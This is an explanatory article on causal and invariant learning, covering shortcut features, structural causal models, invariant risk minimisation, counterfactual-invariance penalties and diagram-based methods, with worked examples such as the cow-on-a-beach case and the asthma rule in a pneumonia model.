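# Causal and invariant learning: making models ignore non-causal features

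## Why ordinary training uses non-causal features

Causal and invariant learning aims to build models that predict an outcome from its causes, or at least from features whose relationship to the outcome stays the same across settings. Ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not that relationship is causal or stable. A standard example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can classify nearly all of them correctly by background color. A network that relies on background color will then fail to recognize a cow on a sandy beach.

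*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the failure to recognize cows on beaches as a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports real examples. Beery and colleagues ran a few photographs through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow in an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for two photographs of cows by the sea.

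Beery and colleagues also tested a classifier more systematically, using pictures from camera traps. These are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in one place, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. The classifier was trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested both at those locations (on other days) and at nine new ones in the same region. Its error rate was 19% at the known locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled with most of the scenery gone. Background was probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera type also vary with location. The classifier dates from 2018, but the problem remains. *WildIng* (2026) presents a wildlife model built for changes of location and evaluates it on camera-trap pictures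 from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

The grass behind the cow is a non-causal feature: an input, or an aspect of one, that predicts the label without causing it. Such a feature is a shortcut if a trained model relies on it and its link to the label can change once the model is in use.

### Causes, interventions and environments

Both definitions use the word "cause", which the field defines precisely with a structural causal model. This model has one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes, called its causal parents, and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child produces a causal graph, which must contain no loops.

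An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. For example, it might hold a variable constant or change how strongly the variable responds to its parents. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses storks to show that a variable can be a good predictor without being useful for intervention. The frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate, because the number of storks does not appear in the equation for births.

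An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a country or a camera location, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. For Arjovsky and colleagues, every permitted intervention creates an environment. They permit an intervention if it keeps the causal graph free of loops, leaves the expected label given its causal parents unchanged, and keeps the noise in the label within a finite range. Everything else may change drastically.

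Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data and picks the model with the lowest average error. Write Rᵉ(f) for the expected error of a model f in environment e. The out-of-distribution error is then the worst case over all environments, including those that nobody has sampled:

R_OOD(f) = max over all e of Rᵉ(f)

Causal parents matter here because the mechanism linking them to the label often stays the same when other parts of the system change. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature is not stable in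 this way, since it depends on how many high stations each country has. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues state that, for their set of environments, a predictor achieves the lowest possible out-of-distribution error exactly when it uses only the label's causal parents.

### Where the misleading link comes from

A feature that does not cause the label can come to predict it in three ways.

In some tasks, called anti-causal, the label causes the input features. Predicting an illness from its symptoms is one example, because the illness causes the symptoms. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues pointed out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that learning problems need not predict effect from cause, and argued that the direction affects which tasks are easy and which are hard. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) describes another example, handwriting recognition, in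 which a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image.

The pen strokes in that image are non-causal, but a digit reader should still use them. A feature can therefore be non-causal without being liable to break, which is why a shortcut is defined as having both properties. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) draws the same distinction between two meanings of "spurious". There is also some dispute about which tasks are anti-causal. In the dialogue that closes the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, one character argues that most image classification is causal, because human annotators choose the labels after looking at the pixels. The other responds with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from someone looking at the image.

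A common cause may produce both the feature and the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Suppose people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers also give more votes. Cheerful wording then predicts votes without causing them. It may also cause some votes, since an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which readers do find more helpful. The same feature can therefore have both a causal and a non-causal link to the label. Non-causal links can easily reverse. *Informativeness and Invariance* gives an example in which reviews tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi, but another group of reviewers could have the opposite tastes.

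Selection of the data may also link a feature and a label that have nothing to do with each other. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, "horror" predicts a high rating inside the collection, even if horror films in general are no better than the rest. Arjovsky and colleagues blame selection for the cows too, since photographers decide which cows end up in the data. (Cows do also live on grass, so selection is probably not the whole story.)

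### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and colleagues give a case small enough to solve by hand:

- X₁ = noise with variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The only causal parent of Y is X₁, while X₂ is an effect of Y. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20.

Take any linear rule aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the equations and using the independence of the noise terms gives its expected squared error:

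(1 − a − b)²s + (1 − b)²s + b²

With equal amounts of data from the two environments, pooling them replaces s by its average, 15. The first term is zero when a = 1 − b, and the remaining error, 15(1 − b)² + b², is smallest at b = 15/16. Ordinary least squares therefore puts a weight of 1/16 on the cause and 15/16 on the effect.

This rule fits the training data very well. Its squared error is about 0.92 in the environment with s = 10 and 0.96 in the one with s = 20, while the causal rule, Y = X₁, has errors of 10 and 20. The optimiser is working correctly. X₂ is a copy of Y with a little noise added, while X₁ misses all the variation that enters at Y.

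Now intervene on X₂, so that it becomes minus Y plus noise, and keep s at 10. The pooled rule's error jumps to about 74. The causal rule's error stays at 10, because nothing in the equation for Y has changed. Working out a few more environments in the same way gives this table:

| Environment | Pooled rule (1/16, 15/16) | Causal rule (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s = 10 (training) | 0.92 | 10 |
| s = 20 (training) | 0.96 | 20 |
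| s = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| s = 10, X₂ = −Y + noise | 74 | 10 |
| s = 10, X₂ held at one million | about 880 billion | 10 |

In the row for s = 0.1, the pooled rule has the larger error even though the link between Y and X₂ is intact. This happens whenever s is below about 0.88, because the pooled rule still puts nearly all its weight on X₂ and so picks up most of its noise. In the last row, the pooled rule's error is unbounded because X₂ can take any value. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that only the causal rule has a finite out-of-distribution error.

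### Why more of the same data does not help

Least squares converges to the weights 1/16 and 15/16. More data makes the estimate of these weights more precise but does not move it towards the causal rule. A held-out test set from the same two environments does not help either, because the pooled rule beats the causal rule there by a factor of more than ten.

The camera-trap results fit this pattern. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures from each location, accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. The first doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the second raised it by 0.4.

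Ordinary training has better prospects when some rule makes no errors in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that driving the training error to zero can then lead to that rule, given data from a great many environments. No such rule exists in the example above, because Y contains noise that is not in X₁. Even where one exists, a large network can usually reach zero training error in several ways, and training tends to favour the simplest, such as detecting a patch of green rather than the shape of a cow.

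A single distribution is compatible with more than one causal explanation. Storks could bring babies, babies could attract storks, or economic development could affect both, and as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, observations of the two quantities cannot distinguish these cases without further assumptions. A third variable often helps, but it doesn't here, because the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ and its reverse, X₁ ← Y ← X₂, imply the same independences. With Gaussian noise, a reversed model can exactly reproduce the distribution of the original data at s = 10. In this model, X₂ has variance 21, Y is 20/21 of X₂ plus noise of variance 20/21, and X₁ is half of Y plus noise of variance 5. X₂ is now the cause, and the rule that survives interventions is Y = (20/21)X₂. No amount of data from s = 10 alone can favour one model over the other.

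Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove more generally that for any structural causal model, there is another that matches it in everything one could observe passively but differs in what happens under some intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in the family of systems it studies, the information missing from even infinite observational data grows with the square of the system's size. Modest assumptions about the underlying model can still justify causal conclusions from observational data, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress, but those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the data.

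### What has to be added

The extra information can be knowledge of the causes. For example, someone who knows that a laboratory records X₂ only after Y has happened can drop X₂. The information can also come from edited examples, such as pictures with a cow pasted onto sand, or from data collected in several environments, if each example is labeled with its environment.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show how much that label is worth. They construct two worlds, each with two equally large environments, in which a digit's shape and its colour both predict a yes-or-no label:

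- In the first world shape is the cause. It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- In the second world colour is the cause. It agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

When data from different environments are pooled, a world in which shape causes the label can't be distinguished from one in which colour does. In both worlds, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, and every combination of shape, colour and label has the same probability. If the environments are kept separate, the cause can be identified as the feature that agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment.

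Lin and colleagues then trained networks on images from each world and tested them in an environment where the non-causal feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% in the first world and 80.1% in the second, because it favoured colour in both and colour was the causal feature only in the second. A method that uses an ordinarily trained model to infer the environments scored 67.2% and 17.8%. It assumes that the ordinary model relies on the non-causal feature, so it fails when that model relies on the causal one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a model when the best rule differs between environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7% when given the true environment labels. Lin and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can identify the invariant features from inputs and labels alone.

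The three-variable example contains the same kind of evidence. When Y is regressed on X₁ and X₂ separately in each environment, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11 in one and 1/21 and 20/21 in the other. A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. Y = X₁ is therefore an invariant predictor, meaning that it uses features for which the same rule is best in every environment. Pooling the data destroys this evidence, but it is standard practice. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers took digits from different writers under different conditions and carefully shuffled them together.

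Having the environments is also not enough if the training objective only reweights them. For instance, minimising the error in the worse of the two training environments raises the weight on X₂ from 15/16 to 20/21 in the example, because the environment with s = 20 always has the larger error.

Ordinary training can still rely on a misleading correlation when the data contain some exceptions to it. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) argues that the training set must include such exceptions, which is a fair minimum for a method that uses only the data. But in the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, constructed in the same way as the first of the two worlds above, colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the training images. Ordinary training still produced a model with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in a test environment where the colours were mostly reversed.

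### Discounting a feature regardless of its frequency

Ordinary training weights exceptions in proportion to their number. Suppose 99 in 100 photographs have the expected background, grass for cows and sand for camels. A classifier that uses only the background is wrong 1% of the time, so training would select it over one that uses only the animal and is wrong 3% of the time. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would narrow the gap and might reverse it, but the weight on grass would still depend on how often grass and cows appear together.

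A model that ignores grass should give the same answer for a given cow on a beach whether one training photograph in ten showed such a scene or one in ten thousand. In the three-variable example, this means a weight of zero on X₂ at every value of s, although the least-squares weight, s/(s + 1), approaches 1 as s grows. The better the feature predicts, the more training error the model has to accept to ignore it. At s = 20, the error is 20 without X₂ and below 1 with it. Whether the extra error is worth accepting depends on how likely the feature is to stop predicting the label.

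Training a model to ignore a non-causal feature is hardest when that feature predicts the label perfectly. If every cow in every environment stands on grass and every camel on sand, the data contain no exceptions to learn from. Comparing environments does not help either, because "grass means cow" is the best possible rule in all of them. Someone has to supply the missing information, either by already knowing that grass does not make an animal a cow or by editing the pictures.

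## Using a causal diagram to decide what the model must ignore

Someone who knows that grass does not make an animal a cow can record this in a causal graph, also called a causal diagram. The diagram implies that some quantities are statistically independent of others. A training algorithm cannot use the diagram directly, but it can measure independence in ordinary data and penalise a model that violates it.

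### Counterfactual invariance

One way to test a text classifier is to change a detail that should not matter, such as "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review, and see whether the prediction moves. Veitch and colleagues turned this test into a definition. Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have resulted from setting Z to z and leaving everything else alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability one,

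f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The definition applies to each example separately and involves inputs that mostly don't exist. Annotators can write some of the missing versions by hand, but ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can check directly whether a model meets the definition.

Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the part of the input that Z does not affect. They prove that this part is well defined if Z takes discrete values, and that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only this part. Any independence that the diagram implies for the unaffected part must therefore hold for the predictions.

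This kind of invariance helps with new data, but only within limits. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) divide the factors behind an image into core factors, which determine the label, and all others. They prove that a model which ignores the other factors and has the lowest possible training error is also optimal in a new environment, provided that all the core factors in that environment occurred in training. For example, a model trained only on adult cows may still misclassify calves even if it ignores the grass around them.

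### Reading the condition off the diagram

Two variables in a diagram can be associated if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. Conditioning on the middle variable closes a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). A collision (A → B ← C) is closed until one conditions on B or on an effect of B. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated in general, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

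Veitch and colleagues apply these rules to the part of the input that Z does not affect. Writing ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given", they derive one condition for each of three cases:

- **Anti-causal task:** f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Suppose a reviewer's star rating Y shapes the text, and Z is the film's genre. Every open path between the genre and the genre-free part of the text passes through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, predictions should therefore have the same distribution for every genre.
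- **Causal task with confounding and no selection:** f(X) ⊥ Z. Take the "helpful" votes of the previous section, where the type of product influences both votes and sentiment. All paths between sentiment and the sentiment-free part of the text collide at the votes, so they stay closed as long as nobody conditions on the votes.
- **Causal task with selection and no confounding:** f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Here an example's chance of entering the data depends on Y and Z. Using the data at all means conditioning on selection, which opens a path, and conditioning on Y closes it again.

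The selection case also assumes that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the input gives no further information about Y once Z and the unaffected part of the input are known. Otherwise conditioning on Y would open another path, for instance through the longer, more helpful reviews that enthusiasts write. All three cases also assume that Z and the unaffected part have no common cause of their own. If they have one, the condition makes the model discard more information than it needs to.

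### Why the condition is not enough

A counterfactually invariant predictor must meet the condition for its case, but a predictor can meet the condition without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose Z is 0 or 1, and one model outputs the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. A second model outputs the toss when Z is 0 and its opposite when Z is 1. Both models output 1 half the time whatever Z is, so their outputs are independent of Z. But for the same toss, changing Z flips the second model's output, so only the first model is counterfactually invariant.

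*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a yes-or-no prediction stays the same when Z changes. It also shows that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant predictors are functions of variables that Z does not affect directly or indirectly. If Z affects every input variable, only a constant prediction is invariant.

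*DISCO* (2025) proves that the condition gives a weaker guarantee. Under its causal model, predictions that are independent of the unwanted variables given Y have no indirect or spurious effects running through those variables. These are average effects, so individual predictions could still change. The coin-toss model is also rather contrived, and whether trained networks behave like it has to be tested.

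### Turning the condition into a penalty

To penalise dependence on Z, one needs a number for how far apart two distributions of predictions are. Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues introduced for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as

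MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(u, v)] + E[k(v, v′)]

Here u and u′ are independent draws from P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q. The kernel k scores the similarity of two values. It is often the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), where σ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. The first and last terms are average similarities within each distribution, and the middle term is the average similarity between P and Q. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) explains that, with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. In practice, one averages k over pairs of examples in a training batch. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased version that leaves out each example's pairing with itself.

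For a yes-or-no attribute and label, the two penalties are:

- for f(X) ⊥ Z: the MMD between predictions at Z = 0 and predictions at Z = 1
- for f(X) ⊥ Z | Y: the same MMD computed separately among examples with Y = 0 and examples with Y = 1, then added up

The training loss becomes the ordinary error plus λ times the penalty. If the model outputs only 0 or 1 and the kernel is Gaussian, the penalty depends only on the gap between the two groups' rates of 1s. In that case, MMD² equals 2(1 − c)(p − q)², where p and q are the two rates and c is the kernel's similarity score for 0 and 1.

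Computing the penalty label by label requires several examples of each label. This does not work for a continuous label such as temperature, because few examples share the same value. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a penalty for this case. Under certain conditions, the penalty is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds.

### Choosing the wrong condition

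An anti-causal task might have two equally common labels, 0 and 1, and an attribute Z that matches the label 80% of the time for each. A perfect predictor always outputs the true label Y. Its output is the same for all examples with the same label, so it satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the right condition here. But it outputs 1 for 80% of the examples with Z = 1 and 20% of those with Z = 0, so it violates f(X) ⊥ Z.

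If someone enforces f(X) ⊥ Z anyway, the predictor must output 1 at the same rate q in both groups. At least |q − 0.8| of its outputs are then wrong in the group with Z = 1, and at least |q − 0.2| are wrong in the group with Z = 0. These fractions add up to at least 0.6 for any q. Because the groups are equally large, at least 30% of all predictions are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. With 95% agreement instead of 80%, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 55%.

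Reaching the 70% also requires the predictor to use Z. With q = 0.5, it must output 1 for every example with Y = 1 and Z = 0, but output 0 for 37.5% of those with Y = 1 and Z = 1. The penalty therefore introduces the dependence on Z that it was supposed to remove. Enforcing both conditions is worse still, because the predictor can then do no better than a coin toss.

Veitch and colleagues found much the same result when they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal task, the model had to predict from a review whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and Z was whether the review's star rating was high or low. The researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text. Models trained with the f(X) ⊥ Z penalty were more sensitive to the swap than models trained with no penalty, while the penalty that matched the task's causal structure reduced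 sensitivity.

In another experiment, they attached artificial tags to common words such as "the" so that the tags predicted the rating. With the matching penalty, switching the tags changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. With the mismatched penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, but low sensitivity came with very low accuracy. So the matching condition brought these models close to counterfactual invariance, even though Fawkes and Evans show that this isn't guaranteed.

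### Matching features across environments

A popular family of methods uses the environment in place of Z and trains the model's internal features to be independent of it, so that they have the same distribution in every environment. Some match the features' means or covariances across environments. Others train a second network to predict the environment from the features, and train the features to make its predictions fail.

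Exact matching is the wrong requirement when the causes vary between environments. In the three-variable example of the previous section, the cause X₁ has variance s = 10 in one training environment and s = 20 in the other. A prediction aX₁ + bX₂ has variance ((a + b)² + b²)s + b², which is equal in the two environments only if a and b are both zero. Exact matching therefore allows only a constant prediction, although Y = X₁ is the right rule in both environments.

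A similar problem arises when a label is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another have a disease. A perfect detector flags 10% and 30%, but a detector with matched outputs has to flag the same share at both, so its error rate, averaged across the two hospitals, is at least 10%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) cites earlier work showing that large differences between label distributions hinder transfer even after the inputs are aligned.

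Matching separately within each label solves the hospital problem if the disease looks the same at both hospitals. It doesn't fix the three-variable example, because with Gaussian noise the variance of X₁ given Y is still s/2. There is also a more basic objection to using the environment as Z. Veitch and colleagues point out that if the environments are websites, a review's quality may well depend on its site, and a prediction of quality doesn't need to be invariant to that.

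### No single condition suits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, generalise the argument to data with several unwanted attributes at once. For a causal task, they derive the condition that the label's causes satisfy under each kind of link between an attribute A and the label Y:

| Link between A and Y | Example | Condition on the causes |
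| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Slide staining that differs by hospital | ⊥ A, and also ⊥ A given Y |
| Y causes A | Backgrounds chosen to suit the bird | ⊥ A given Y |
| Common cause | Product type affects sentiment and votes | ⊥ A |
| Selection | Only films with 100 reviews included | ⊥ A given Y |

No condition holds in all four rows. Kaur and colleagues prove from this that any method with one fixed condition will fail on some dataset, meaning that its error will change when the link between A and Y changes. If the causes also vary between environments, the conditions hold only within each environment. Like Veitch and colleagues, they find that for anti-causal tasks, conditioning on Y is right for every kind of link.

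Their own method, CACM, asks the user what kind of link each attribute has and applies the corresponding MMD penalty. They compared it with ordinary training and 14 other methods on handwritten digits and on photographs of toys. In each dataset the label influenced one attribute (colour or lighting), and another varied independently of it (rotation or camera angle). These are the accuracies in an unseen environment, in per cent:

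| Shift | Ordinary training | Best other method | CACM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: camera angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys: both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |

The table probably overstates the benefit of causal reasoning. CACM received the colour or lighting of each training picture, while the other methods received only the environments. In the rotation and camera-angle rows, where every method had the same information, CACM had no real advantage. Kaur and colleagues also tuned all the methods on validation data that resembled the test environment, which a real user would not have.

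A fairer test keeps the information fixed and changes only the condition. For the toys with shifting lighting, accuracy was 72.7% with features independent of lighting, 79.7% with independence given the label, and 85.4% with independence given both label and environment. The last condition is the correct one because the environments contained different toys. Even the worst condition beat ordinary training here, but only with a well-chosen weight. Increasing the weight on a wrong condition pushed accuracy below 40%, while accuracy stayed steady under the correct condition.

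### Working from a known graph

A fuller diagram lets modellers mark the mechanisms that are likely to change and build a predictor that does not depend on them. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The effects of cancer and aspirin on pain should be the same everywhere, but prescribing policy varies between hospitals.

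The simplest remedy is to keep only inputs whose relationship to cancer is stable, but no input in this diagram qualifies. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← policy, and so does conditioning on pain, which is an effect of aspirin. Without these inputs, the model can predict only the overall rate of cancer.

Subbaswamy and colleagues propose "graph surgery" instead. They delete the arrows into aspirin, as if someone had assigned it by intervention, and predict from what remains:

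P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

In an invented example, 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 20% of the others have pain. With aspirin, the figures are 40% and 5%. A patient in pain then has a 31% chance of cancer without aspirin and a 47% chance with it. Aspirin changes how a doctor should interpret the pain, but it no longer counts as a sign that the patient smokes.

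When the diagram includes unrecorded variables, the data do not always determine the quantity that surgery requires. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for a version the data do determine. They prove that any predictor it returns is stable, and that if it fails, no stable predictor of this kind exists. In simulations of the cancer example, ordinary regression was more accurate than the surgery method near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as prescribing policy moved away from them. The surgery method's error stayed nearly constant and was lower than the error from predicting from the overall rate.

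Salaudeen and Koyejo assume a causal diagram in which unmeasured causes produce the label, the label produces unmeasured effects, and the input mixes these causes and effects. Their method learns two sets of features, one meant for the causes and one for the effects. It requires the best rule for predicting the label from the first set to be the same in every environment, and the two sets to be independent given the label, which they call target-conditioned independence.

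The second requirement prevents the method from finding only some of the causes. Conditioning on the label makes its causes associated with each other, so the method cannot split them between the two sets without breaking the independence. Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that the requirements together recover exactly the causes if the two sets jointly keep all the information about the label. They also show that the method may confuse effects with causes if the effects happen to predict the label equally well in every environment.

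### When the diagram is wrong

These guarantees all assume a correct diagram. If prescribing policy varies but nobody has marked it as variable, the surgery algorithm will return a predictor that it wrongly labels as stable. Kaur and colleagues deliberately swapped the roles of lighting and camera angle in the diagram for the toys. Accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, which erased most of the gain over ordinary training (64.0%).

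Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a diagram they had guessed. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, holding out one season at a time over two years. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests. They suggest that it tends to help in seasons where ordinary regression does badly, but its worst result came in one of those seasons, with a squared error of 54.8 against 47.7 for ordinary regression. These results are respectable for a guessed diagram but are weak evidence that the diagram was right.

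Data can test some parts of a diagram. A standard independence test shows whether an attribute has any link to the label. Under the cancer diagram, the rate of pain for a given diagnosis and aspirin use should be the same at every hospital, so records from two hospitals could refute it. (If both hospitals prescribe in the same way, a wrong diagram could pass too.)

The kind of link is harder to establish. Kaur and colleagues show that data from several environments can reveal it if someone has recorded every attribute, all the linked attributes have the same kind of link, and the causes do not vary with the environment:

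1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attributes, the link comes from selection.
2. If not, and the input is independent of the environment given the attributes and the label, the label causes the attributes.
3. Otherwise there is a common cause.

When the causes do vary with the environment, the data can't distinguish the three, and a person has to decide. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) notes that knowledge of the task can sometimes narrow the possibilities enough. Often it is enough to know how the data was collected. The makers of Waterbirds, a standard test set, pasted each bird onto a background chosen according to its type, so the label causes the background. But this only helps with attributes that someone has recorded, and CACM cannot remove the influence of the others.

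## Building prior knowledge into the model

The independence penalties in the previous section need examples where the unwanted feature and the label disagree. A designer who knows that a feature is non-causal can do without such examples by restricting the model itself.

Training searches for a low-error function among those the model can represent. If none of these functions depends on grass, the model cannot use the correlation between grass and cows, even if it holds in every photograph. Penalizing dependence on grass has nearly the same effect, as long as the penalty is large enough to outweigh the accuracy gained by using grass.

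For the same reason, more data does not correct a constraint that excludes the right rule. Training only converges on the best of the wrong rules that the constraint permits. A mistaken constraint can even give a lower error on held-out data than a correct one. In the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the best rule at s = 10 has an error of 0.91. Forbidding the effect X₂ raises the error to 10, while forbidding the cause X₁ raises it only to 0.95, so choosing between these two constraints by accuracy would select the wrong one.

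### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, a set of if-then rules, contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

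Asthma does affect the risk of death, so it is not strictly a non-causal feature here. It makes pneumonia more dangerous but also leads to better care, which is a problem because the model was supposed to help decide who got that care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die when treated in intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. The model learns the 5% rate from the records, so it ranks asthmatics as lower risk than other patients and recommends sending them home, where 20% would die.

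More records would have made the 5% estimate more precise but added almost no information about the 20%, because hospitals rarely sent such patients home. Assigning care at random would reveal the 20%, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical. A held-out test set doesn't expose the problem, because its patients received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out that a model scores better on the test set when it predicts the pattern. He considers the same model good for health insurers, who presumably want to know what happens under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

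Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original study. On one dataset they had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because they knew how to fix the asthma problem in a network but could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

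Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a model that adds up separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so it was readable without performing worse than either.

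The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but now a clinician could see it and either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before editing the terms. To redraw the asthma term, the clinician must also choose how much asthma raises the risk, and cannot use the records to confirm that choice.

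### Leaving the input out

The simplest constraint is to delete an input and retrain the model. The designer only has to know which input to delete, but deletion works fully only if the remaining inputs carry no information about the deleted one.

The pneumonia records also include wheezing. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, that 80% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients wheeze, and that asthma lowers the fitted risk score by 1 while wheezing has no effect of its own. Then 47% of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 2% of those who don't. A least-squares model without the asthma column will therefore give wheezing a weight of −0.45. With several inputs that correlate with asthma, a model can recover most of the asthma effect that the designer tried to remove.

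Deleting the asthma term from a trained model is therefore different from deleting the asthma column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining would change the curves for the remaining inputs because they are correlated with the missing one. If the clinician deletes only the term, wheezing keeps its original weight, which is zero in this example. In practice, though, the original training may already have spread some of asthma's effect over related inputs.

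Leaving out a genuine cause also distorts a model's other weights. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) discusses a model that predicts the taste rating of red wines from 11 ingredients, of which alcohol has the most influence. Alcohol is strongly correlated with some of the others, so when it is left out, their weights absorb part of its influence. Janzing cites an estimate that this distortion makes up about 80% of the squared length of the remaining weight vector.

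### Monotonicity and other shape constraints

Sometimes the designer knows the direction of an effect but not its size. An additive model can force a curve to rise, and a tree-based model can reject any split that breaks the required order. A neural network can enforce the direction with non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease.

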